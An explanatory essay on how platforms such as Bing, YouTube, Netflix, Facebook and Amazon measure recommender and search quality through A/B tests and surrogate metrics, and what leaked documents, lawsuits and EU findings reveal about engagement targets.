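A recommender designed to introduce people to unfamiliar things, or to help them finish sooner and leave, may score badly in an offline test because its recommendations don't match their past behavior. If a company uses the test to decide which recommenders to try live, it may reject this one without running the experiment that could show whether people would have preferred it.

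## Live experiments run by platforms

During an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a fault gave some users very poor results. Their queries per person rose by over 10% and revenue per person by over 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people had to search again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and that they clicked on more advertisements because these had become more relevant compared with the ordinary results. Microsoft's executives judged Bing by its share of all searches and by its revenue, so the faulty version counted as a success on both measures.

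### What random assignment settles

An A/B test assigns people at random, so its two groups, if large, contain similar proportions of busy people and people with time to spare. If the groups' behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the change being tested caused the difference. Amazon did not assign people at random when it compared users of its shopping assistant with non-users, so those groups may have differed from the start.

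Random assignment also helps companies discover when they are wrong about their own ideas. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measures they were meant to improve. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, show two lists of programmes similar to *House of Cards*. People often think the list that includes the original version of the series is better, but the list that leans more towards popular programmes did better in a live test.

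"Better" here means better on the measures Netflix had chosen. Bing's experiment correctly showed that worse results caused people to search more. To judge whether more searching was good, Microsoft also had to know what people use a search engine for, which a randomised experiment can't show.

### Which part of the total should rise

Kohavi and colleagues break the number of queries into three parts:

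queries per month = users × (sessions ÷ user) × (queries ÷ session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The company decides how many users are in each group, so a change to the search results can affect the total number of queries only through sessions per user and queries per session. If the results improve, sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back with new questions, and queries per session should fall because people need fewer attempts to answer each one. The figures below are invented.

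| Version | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Worse results, at first | 10 | 2.3 | 23.0 |
| Worse results, after people lose patience | 8 | 2.3 | 18.4 |
| Better results, after people notice | 12 | 1.8 | 21.6 |

In a short test, worse search results would score higher on total queries. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to decide whether a change goes live. Queries per session is harder to use, because it falls both when people find an answer quickly and when they give up.

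Microsoft researchers later made Bing's results worse on purpose. People first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often, according to a summary in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. A three-day test could pick up the extra searches but end before people started coming back less often.

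### How Google measured ad blindness

A search company can earn more today by showing more advertisements, but may earn less later if people learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured this learning. Running an A/B test for several months was not enough, because the immediate effect of the extra advertisements varied with the season and with other changes to the site, which could easily hide a slow change in people's habits.

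They solved this by showing both groups the same advertisements after the test. If the people who had seen more advertisements for months still clicked less, they had learned to do so. Suppose a company shows one group 8% more advertisements, and revenue from that group at first rises by 8%. After three months, the company shows both groups the same pages. The group that had seen more advertisements clicks on 2.7% of them, and the other group clicks on 3%. The first group's click rate has fallen by a tenth, so the extra advertisements would now bring in 1.08 × 0.9, or about 97%, of the original revenue.

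This method produces a result only after the test ends. To track users' learning during the test, Google also picked a new random group each day from people who normally saw the usual number of advertisements, and showed them the heavier version for that day only. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of page, but only the long-term group had had time to adapt. The difference in behaviour between the groups grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

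*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) attributes changes in people's willingness to click on advertisements to the quality of those they had already seen or clicked. Relevant advertisements that led to good pages made people more willing to click on others. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the paper reports that this was good for both users and the business.

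The method is limited because Google tracked browser cookies, which represent people imperfectly. Each study also usually took about three months, so Google's model for predicting long-term effects is based on few observations. Three months may be too short to capture the full effects on other services. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of advertising after a year could be more than double those at two months. Another limit is that Google measured people's willingness to click on advertisements, which matters more to Google than to people searching for information.

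### YouTube's changes of metric

YouTube ranked videos by clicks until March 2012, which led to a problem much like Bing's. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes someone searching for footage of a fight. The thumbnail shows a punch, but the video is of a man in his living room talking about the fight. The person tries another video, then another, and the system counts every click as a success.

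YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared recommending videos by their views to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. When the company switched its main measure from views to watch time, views fell by about 20% in a day, but the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. If YouTube had still judged itself by views, it would probably have reversed the change.

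Watch time made misleading thumbnails less profitable, but YouTube also said, in a 2012 post for video makers, that more watching was a signal of happier viewers. Linden recounts an executive's email arguing that the company should aim for "watch time, and only watch time". This reasoning again relies on revealed preference, which fails when people keep watching after they have had enough, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system, Cristos Goodrow, who ran the system, gives the example of his own late nights watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

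By then YouTube was also measuring "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars in a survey. In Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, says the company uses likes, dislikes and survey answers to learn how people feel about their time on the platform. Neither account gives the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much satisfaction counts when it conflicts with watch time. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

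YouTube also ran two experiments in which the first result was misleading. In one, it demoted tabloid-style videos. According to Sigerson and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. YouTube itself reported a rise of 0.5% over two and a half months.

In the other case, surveyed viewers said the biggest problem with their homepage was too many videos they had already watched. Beaupré told Linden that showing fewer of them reduced viewing from the homepage but raised viewing across YouTube, and that the gains grew over several months. A team responsible only for the homepage could have rejected the change. Linden's excerpt gives no figures, and some viewers may have been worse off even though total viewing rose, such as parents who replay the same lullaby every night.

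### Netflix's long tests

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that Netflix typically ran its tests for two to six months to see whether a new algorithm made people keep their subscriptions. They considered maximising revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximising the service's value to members, because subscriptions were Netflix's only source of revenue at the time and were easy to cancel.

Cancellations are too rare to be a convenient measure. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that only a very meaningful improvement changes retention by even 0.1 percentage points. If about half the members in a test stay subscribed, Netflix needs roughly 2 million people in each group to detect a difference that small. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000,000), or 0.05 percentage points, and a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

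Netflix also measured viewing hours, which respond more readily than retention and were strongly correlated with it. But hours favour long series, since finding one may lead to 60 hours of viewing, while finding a film that someone loves leads to two. Counting newly discovered titles instead overcorrects in favour of films. The time people take to start watching is also ambiguous, since a quick start may mean good suggestions or a hasty choice.

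When retention rose in a test but viewing didn't, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt usually assumed the gain was due to chance and ran the test again, and the gain usually disappeared. This is sensible statistics, but it could disadvantage a recommender that helped members find what they wanted, watch less and stay subscribed, because its first good result would look like chance.

### Predicting months from days

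Long tests are expensive, and a company can't run thousands of them a year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined whether Netflix could have decided sooner. They compared estimates based on the first 14 days with results measured at 63 days for 1,098 versions of the service. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

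The early estimates identified only 65% to 79% of the tests that showed a clear gain at 63 days. Overall agreement can still be high because most changes do little. If 100 of 1,000 changes are real improvements, and the early estimates miss 30 of them but classify the other 970 changes correctly, the overall agreement is 97%.

Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted did not think it was a common problem for an early gain to become a later loss, or vice versa. They thought public accounts probably overstate how often such reversals happen because they are more interesting to read about. Microsoft had looked for experiments in which a clear result later became a clear result in the opposite direction, and found none. The cases of Bing, YouTube's tabloid videos and already-watched recommendations are therefore poor evidence of how often short tests mislead.

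But the experts identified several kinds of change whose effects are more likely to reverse, including changes to the quality or relevance of what people see. Facebook, for example, removed some of its penalties for low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, the number of posts shown to them was up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications most relevant to them. Time on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

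An effect can change in size over time without changing direction. On social media, a ranking change may take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 15% of it will be present after a week.

To estimate long-term effects, companies use a "surrogate", a short-term measure or combination of measures that predicts the long-term one. The simplest is the early value of the same measure, such as the effect on daily users in the first week, and Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to improve on. A company can also fit a model to its records of how users behaved in one week and again six months later. But someone with a lot of free time may watch heavily in both periods, so early viewing can predict later viewing without causing it. In the Pandora study, methods based on such records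 were often wrong about the size of long-term effects and sometimes about their direction.

Learning from past experiments is safer, but chance can create a false pattern there too. If one group happens to contain slightly keener users, its early and late figures will both be high. Across many tests, early gains then seem to predict late ones even if none of the changes had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, and check whether the two effects are correlated across experiments.

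Sigerson and colleagues add that few companies have enough long experiments for this, and that teams tend to stop obviously bad ones early, so there is little evidence of how those changes affect people over time. Goodhart's law also applies to surrogates. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days. This raises day-7 activity without giving anyone a better reason to return.

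### The case for ranking by engagement

The best defence of engagement ranking is that people who get it come back more often. Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, makes this argument in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023). He writes that companies value engagement mainly as a means to retention and would give up a lot of engagement to gain more daily users. Teams have engagement targets largely because engagement is easier to measure.

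Cunningham reports that, in experiments, ranked feeds typically raise long-term daily use by a single-digit percentage and time spent by a double-digit percentage, compared with chronological feeds, which mostly show the newest posts first. In Meta's 2020 experiments, switching people to a chronological feed reduced their time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%, averaged over three months. Ranking therefore increased time spent by 25% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram, relative to the chronological feed.

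Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that several platforms kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users continued to visit less. This suggests that engagement ranking does more than trick people into one more click, since many of them should eventually have tired of that.

Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones does not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the ranked feeds also use measures of quality and the "chronological" feeds often keep some filters. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, like the untuned ones in offline research. Someone who follows 500 accounts may miss a sister's wedding photographs because a news outlet posted 40 times that afternoon. Almost any sensible ranking would fix this, including one based on what the person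 had asked to see.

A recommender system's advantage can be much smaller when it is compared with a stronger alternative. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that engagement at Netflix would fall by 12% if the company recommended by popularity, but by only 4% if it used matrix factorisation, an older technique that predicts tastes from patterns in past viewing. These estimates come from a statistical model, which the researchers checked against an experiment that randomly altered recommendations. The estimates measure viewing, so they don't show how much members would miss the current system.

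Cunningham's argument supports ranking by engagement over a chronological feed, but also supports adding other information to the ranking. He compares relying on engagement alone to choosing apples by how they look, which leads growers to offer beautiful, tasteless fruit. Posts with high predicted engagement are often misleading or otherwise poor, and many platforms have found that adding measures of quality increases retention.

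### Benefit, habit or nowhere else to go

Retention has an advantage over engagement because people usually decide whether to open an app before they see what is in the feed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, that decision depends more on System 2. But people also return out of habit, or because they can't get what they need elsewhere.

Both groups in an A/B test have the same alternatives to the app, so a lack of alternatives can't explain why one group returns more often. But it can hide harm, because people who need an app will keep opening it even if the feed gets much worse. Habit can create a difference between the groups, because a change may make people check the app more automatically. A rise in retention could therefore mean that the change helped users or that it made checking the app more habitual, and unchanged retention could mean that the change was harmless or that users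 had no alternative.

Pinterest tested badges, the small markers that alert people to something new. According to Sigerson and colleagues, daily use rose by 7% at first and was still 2.5% higher over the long run. A badge can bring people back without improving any of the recommendations they find, though some people may have been glad of the alert.

Further experiments could help to separate the explanations, because each predicts a different response.

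| Main reason for returning | If recommendations get worse | If alerts stop | If a good rival appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is useful | Visits fall | Little change | Some people switch |
| Habit | Little change at first | Visits fall | Little change at first |
| No alternative | Little change | Little change | Many people switch |

A company can worsen its own recommendations or turn off alerts, but it can't randomly give some users a good competing service. People also have mixed reasons for staying or leaving. Netflix comes closer than a free app to a clean test of whether users want to stay, because its members pay every month. But staying requires no action, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt note that many cancellations came from failed payments rather than decisions to leave.

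Companies could also ask people whether they are better off, but ordinary ranking changes rarely change the answers enough to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Even Facebook's large ranking change of 2018 had little effect on satisfaction surveys. By the usual formula, detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 157,000 answers in each group. An experiment that finds no benefit or harm is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

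### Novelty, other people and feedback

People sometimes react to a change because it is new. At Netflix, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that a new algorithm could look good to existing members only because it showed them titles they had overlooked, while a new way of searching could look bad because they had to relearn it. Netflix preferred to test on new members, who had no old habits, but there were fewer of them, and their free first month delayed any measure of cancellations. Some companies instead discard the first few days of data, which removes the effect of initial curiosity but not of responses that take months to develop.

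Short tests also overrepresent frequent users. Someone who opens an app once a month may not appear in a one-week experiment, so the test can miss people who have almost given up on the service.

Experiments can also mislead because users affect one another. Suppose a social network changes Ana's feed in a way that provokes her into writing more angry replies. Her activity counts in favour of the change. Ben, who is in the comparison group, receives the replies and starts visiting less. This lowers the comparison group's figures and makes the change look even better. If Ana instead writes more kind replies and Ben visits more often, the test will understate the benefit.

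People who make posts and videos may not react until a change reaches everyone. After YouTube switched to watch time, some of them phoned Goodrow to complain that their views had collapsed. One had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. A test on a small share of viewers couldn't have shown how the supply of videos would respond, because it would have given these people little reason to change what they made. Netflix's tests could also miss the effect of word of mouth, because members who like the service may recommend it to friends outside the test. By comparing countries, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that a change might attract about one new member for each existing member it persuaded to stay, but they called such estimates "quite unreliable".

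Recommenders also learn from behaviour that they helped to cause. During a test, a new system may train mostly on records of how people used the old one. Suppose a music service needs 1,000 plays of a song to predict who will like it. A new system that suggests unfamiliar songs to 1% of users might collect 50 plays of one song during the test, then 5,000 in the same length of time after launching to all users. The test would measure the system before it had enough data to make good predictions.

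The loop can also make a system worse, as in Lerman's account. To keep one version's effects out of the other's training data, a company could train each version only on data from its own users, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that this can make the experiment differ from the launched system. Engineers also often keep updating the new version during longer tests, so after a year the company may be measuring the combined effect of dozens of changes.

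### Which results companies publish

Most of this evidence comes from companies that chose which experiments to describe. Kohavi worked for Microsoft, Hohnhold for Google and Gomez-Uribe for Netflix. Sigerson and colleagues include staff from several large platforms, and some of their conclusions rest on what participants said in the workshop. Their access is valuable, but readers usually can't examine the data or find out how many experiments went unpublished.

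Published experiments probably overrepresent surprising reversals, which make better stories than the thousands of tests in which little changed. They probably also overrepresent reversals that turned out well for the company, such as Google showing fewer advertisements without hurting its business, or YouTube demoting tabloid videos and gaining watch time. A company has much less reason to publish an experiment in which serving people better permanently reduced its traffic.

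Cunningham writes that reducing content such as abuse, nudity and extremely partisan politics often lowers retention, and that platforms accept the loss partly on principle and partly to avoid trouble with advertisers, regulators and the press. This is evidence against the idea that treating users well always increases retention. Part of the record of what happened when Facebook removed its quality penalties comes from a leaked internal document.

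## Internal documents and court cases about engagement targets

Companies choose which experiments to publish but have less control over what leaks and lawsuits reveal. A departing employee may copy internal files, and in a lawsuit each side can demand the other's emails, research and test results. These documents are good evidence of what staff measured, what they believed and what their managers decided. They sometimes include things a company is unlikely to announce, such as a proposal that managers rejected because it would lower a metric.

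Leaked documents and court filings are poor evidence of a company's usual practice. People who leak files tend to choose the alarming ones, and lawyers choose the lines that help them win. A memo may come from someone who was mistaken, or who was arguing against a decision that colleagues later reversed. Even if staff sincerely believed that a feature harmed people, it would take experiments on users to establish whether it did.

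### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the goal of the teams that ran the news feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Later that month, he reported that showing fewer viral videos had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day.

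Facebook measured what was "meaningful" by counting interactions, even though the change appeared to give up engagement to serve users better. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described the points system used for this in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), drawing on documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

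| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook treated a comment as more meaningful than a like because commenting takes more effort, but the system did not distinguish a kind comment from a furious one. An invented example shows the effect, leaving out the adjustments for friends and strangers.

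| Post | Likes | Emoji reactions | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a new baby | 300 | 20 "love" | 4 | 300 + 100 + 120 = 520 |
| Accusation against a politician | 40 | 60 "angry" | 15 | 40 + 300 + 450 = 790 |

Far more people reacted to the baby, but the accusation scores higher because it started an argument.

According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's data scientists warned that the new approach had unhealthy side effects on political posts and news. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they posted in response to the new ranking, an example of Goodhart's law. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result.

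The documents also show that comments, likes and reshares had been falling during 2017, and that staff worried people might eventually stop using Facebook. The change was therefore partly an attempt to get people interacting again. Zuckerberg's stated aim may still have been sincere, since a company can want livelier conversations to benefit both its users and itself.

Facebook staff proposed several corrections, such as no longer boosting posts that the system expected to produce long chains of reshares and comments. In an early test on posts about politics and health, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led work on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff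 with MSI impact". MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was the metric that was supposed to represent users' interests.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post traced Facebook's repeated changes to the weights on emoji reactions in *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (2021). From 2017 each reaction counted as five likes, and in 2018 Facebook reduced the angry reaction to four. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each.

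Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Staff had spent years debating a trade-off that turned out, here, to be very small or absent. But the correction removed only one signal. If comments kept their old value, it would reduce the accusation in the example above to 490 points and the photograph to 460, so the accusation would still rank first because of the argument in its comments.

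Facebook disputed that its formula was responsible for political anger. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any system of this kind and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce the damage. In August 2021, shortly before the Journal's article, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

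The documents are strong evidence that staff identified a flaw in the metric and that managers weighed proposed fixes against their effect on the metric, but weaker evidence about the size of the damage. The Polish estimate came from people who were explaining their own negative campaigning and so had a reason to blame Facebook. The effect of removing the weight on anger is better supported, because Facebook could compare what people saw before and after the change.

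### Irrelevant advertisements in Amazon's search results

Facebook's staff disagreed about what their metric represented, whereas Amazon's executives allegedly understood the harm to shoppers and accepted it because it was profitable.

In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Most of the case concerns prices and the treatment of sellers, but the FTC also alleges that Amazon filled its search results with paid advertisements, including some that had little to do with the shopper's search. According to the complaint, Amazon's staff called irrelevant advertisements "defects". In one alleged example, a search for water bottles returned an advertisement for buck urine, which hunters use to attract deer.

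The FTC also alleges that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told executives to "accept more defects" because advertising brought in more money than the company lost by making shopping worse. It alleges that an executive acknowledged that helpful ordinary results could hardly compete with "barely relevant sponsored content".

Invented numbers can illustrate the alleged trade-off. Suppose Amazon adds an irrelevant advertisement to 1,000 pages of search results. Three shoppers give up on purchases that would each have earned the company $10, so it loses $30, but advertisers pay it $50 for clicks. Amazon gains $20, although shoppers found less of what they wanted and the 997 who didn't give up had to scroll past a useless advertisement.

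An A/B test would not prevent this, because even if it measured the lost sales and the advertising income correctly, the company would still choose the extra advertisement. A longer test might change the decision if annoyed shoppers eventually left, as users began to leave Bing. The FTC argues that Amazon doesn't have to worry much about this because its shoppers have few good alternatives. If that is correct, the company would get little warning of shoppers' annoyance from retention.

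Amazon denies breaking the law. When the FTC sued, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the practices at issue had given customers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery. In 2024 the judge, John Chun, allowed most of the case to continue, which means only that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if the FTC proved it.

No court has yet decided whether the FTC's allegations against Amazon are true. In October 2026, the two sides argued over whether the trial could still begin in late March, because a California judge had called the January date for another Amazon trial unrealistic (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). At the end of November, the trial was still set for March 29, 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). A judge in Seattle will hear the case without a jury.

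The FTC brought a separate case against Amazon about advertising on August 31, 2026. Selyukh (2026), in *The U.S. sues Amazon again*, reports that the agency and 22 states accuse the company of making billions by manipulating what brands and sellers paid for advertisements. The alleged victims are advertisers, so the case is less relevant to whether shoppers find what they want.

In its reply to the second suit, Amazon (2026) states that it improved the relevance of its advertisements and that conversion rates rose by 24% from 2021 to 2025. A conversion rate is usually the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, so a rise means that the people who clicked were more often interested in the product. But the rate doesn't include someone who searches for a water bottle and scrolls past an advertisement for buck urine without clicking, so the FTC's allegation and Amazon's figure could both be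 accurate.

### What Meta's documents show about its targets

Young people, families, school districts and states have filed thousands of lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it designed its services to be hard to stop using. Many of Meta's internal documents have become public through these lawsuits.

In January 2021 Max Eulenstein, a vice-president of product at Meta, wrote in an internal email that nobody wakes up wanting to open Instagram as many times as possible that day, "but that's exactly what our product teams are trying to do." Tech Daily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* quotes the email from court documents. The email is unusually direct evidence that a senior manager saw a difference between the company's target and its users' intentions. It doesn't show whether the target later changed, and Eulenstein may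 have written it to argue for a change.

Zuckerberg faced questions about similar targets when he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026. Reuters reported that the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. He replied that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach. According to press accounts, the lawyer also showed him a newer document with Instagram milestones that rose from 40 minutes of daily use in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg described these as a way for senior managers to check how the company was doing, not as goals for its teams.

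This distinction matters less than it may seem to, because teams can learn what senior managers are watching even if nobody gives them a formal target. But businesses routinely make forecasts, and an expected rise of six minutes over three years doesn't show how anyone tried to achieve it. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that many of the documents were nearly ten years old and that "we do not goal on teen time spent today". That statement covers only teenagers, time spent and the present, so it doesn't rule out goals based on visits or on adults' use.

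In a brief unsealed in November 2025, plaintiffs alleged that Meta had tested hiding the number of likes on posts and found that this made people less likely to feel worse about themselves. They alleged that the company dropped its plan to hide them for everyone after staff found the change "pretty negative to FB metrics". They also alleged that Meta delayed making teenagers' accounts private by default after its growth team predicted a loss of 1.5 million teenage users. Time magazine reported these claims and Meta's reply that the plaintiffs had relied on selected quotations and misinformed opinions to give a misleading picture.

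In 2024 a faulty redaction in Kentucky's complaint against TikTok revealed internal findings about a tool for limiting use, a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported that it reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager had written that the aim was not to reduce time spent, and the complaint alleged that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok said the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

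The reduction of 1.5 minutes could mean that teenagers wanted to keep using the app, or that the prompt was too easy to dismiss to help those who wanted to stop. TikTok could have asked them whether they wanted a firmer limit. But if the project manager's message is representative, TikTok would not have welcomed a tool that greatly reduced use, even if teenagers had asked for it.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

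Juries found against Meta in two different kinds of case within two days. On March 24, 2026, a jury in New Mexico ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties for violating the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about the sexual exploitation of children and what Meta had told the public about safety, so the verdict provides little evidence about how Meta ranks posts.

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court by her initials, K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and notifications. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial.

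On March 25 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, so Meta's share was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal the Los Angeles verdict and argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site.

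In the Los Angeles case, one jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial cause of one person's harm. The verdict doesn't measure how often this happens. The jurors considered the features and the companies' warnings together, so the verdict can't show how much of the harm came from the recommender system and how much came from other features, such as notifications.

### Meta's settlement with the states

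A larger case went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. States accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that a ruling in June had sent the claims about design and deception to trial. The privacy organisation EPIC explains that the states relied heavily on research and messages they had obtained from Meta.

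The trial lasted just over a week. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that witnesses described a culture focused on gaining users and testified that few teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders. On August 26, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned both sides about the agreement that day and largely supported it. When the states announced the agreement, the court still had to approve it through a consent judgment, which would make its terms legally binding.

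Under the agreement, Meta would pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The amount depends on whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, and Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely that was. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). New Mexico and Florida did not settle, and lawsuits by individuals and schools can also continue.

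The main limits apply to users under 18, and some become stricter if the other companies accept comparable terms.

| Feature | Meta's obligation | If the other companies agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, for five years | One hour on each platform, for ten years |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | No access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |
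| Continuous use | Pauses after 15 minutes without a break, and again at 60 and 90 minutes | |
| Notifications | Off during school hours and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | |
| Likes and reactions | Numbers hidden | |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also let teenagers turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalised. EPIC adds that parents can make either choice the default. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and whether the measures work.

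The limits address a weakness in tools like "Take a Break", which help only people who turn them on. They also require Meta to hide like counts, the change it had allegedly abandoned because of its effect on metrics. But Gonzalez Rogers worried that teenagers would find ways around the parental controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents would not or could not supervise them.

Like watch time, the limits also have the weakness of counting all minutes as equal. A teenager following a guitar lesson gets the same pause after 15 minutes as one scrolling without enjoying it. A parent decides whether to lift the daily limit, and the parent's wishes may differ from the teenager's. None of the terms the attorneys general announced changes what the personalised feed is designed to maximise. Meta could rank posts as before within the permitted two hours, although it would gain less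 from keeping a teenager watching.

Because Meta settled, the jury never decided whether the states' allegations were true. The size of the payment could reflect the strength of the evidence, the possible penalties or the publicity.

### The European Commission's findings on addictive design

The European Commission has gone further in treating the recommender itself as part of the problem. It enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create and to offer certain controls over recommendations.

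On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding people with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode". This is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' account of System 1.

The Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It considered the existing time limits too easy to dismiss and suggested turning off infinite scrolling over time, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

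The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram on July 10. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), writing for The Next Web, reports that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scrolling or risk a fine of up to $12 billion. The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

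Neither finding is final, and both companies have the right to examine the Commission's evidence and respond before it decides. The Act's test also differs from the one in the American lawsuits. The Commission can find a breach if a company failed to assess and reduce a risk properly, without proving that the design injured a particular person.

The Commission and the companies can interpret the same records in opposite ways. A team trying to increase visits would count someone who opens an app 20 times a day as a success, while the Commission treats frequent opening as a possible sign of compulsion. Either interpretation could be wrong if it ignores what the person was trying to do.

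## Independent studies comparing feeds with what users say they want

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) argues that popular recommenders maximise things only weakly related to what users care about. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied by asking how anyone could measure whether such a system serves its users' interests. The engineer pointed out that people would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random selection, so by that standard the system already worked, but a higher standard was harder to define. If Netflix recommended the uplifting documentaries people say they want instead of the crime shows they watch, and more members cancelled, it would be unclear which they really preferred.

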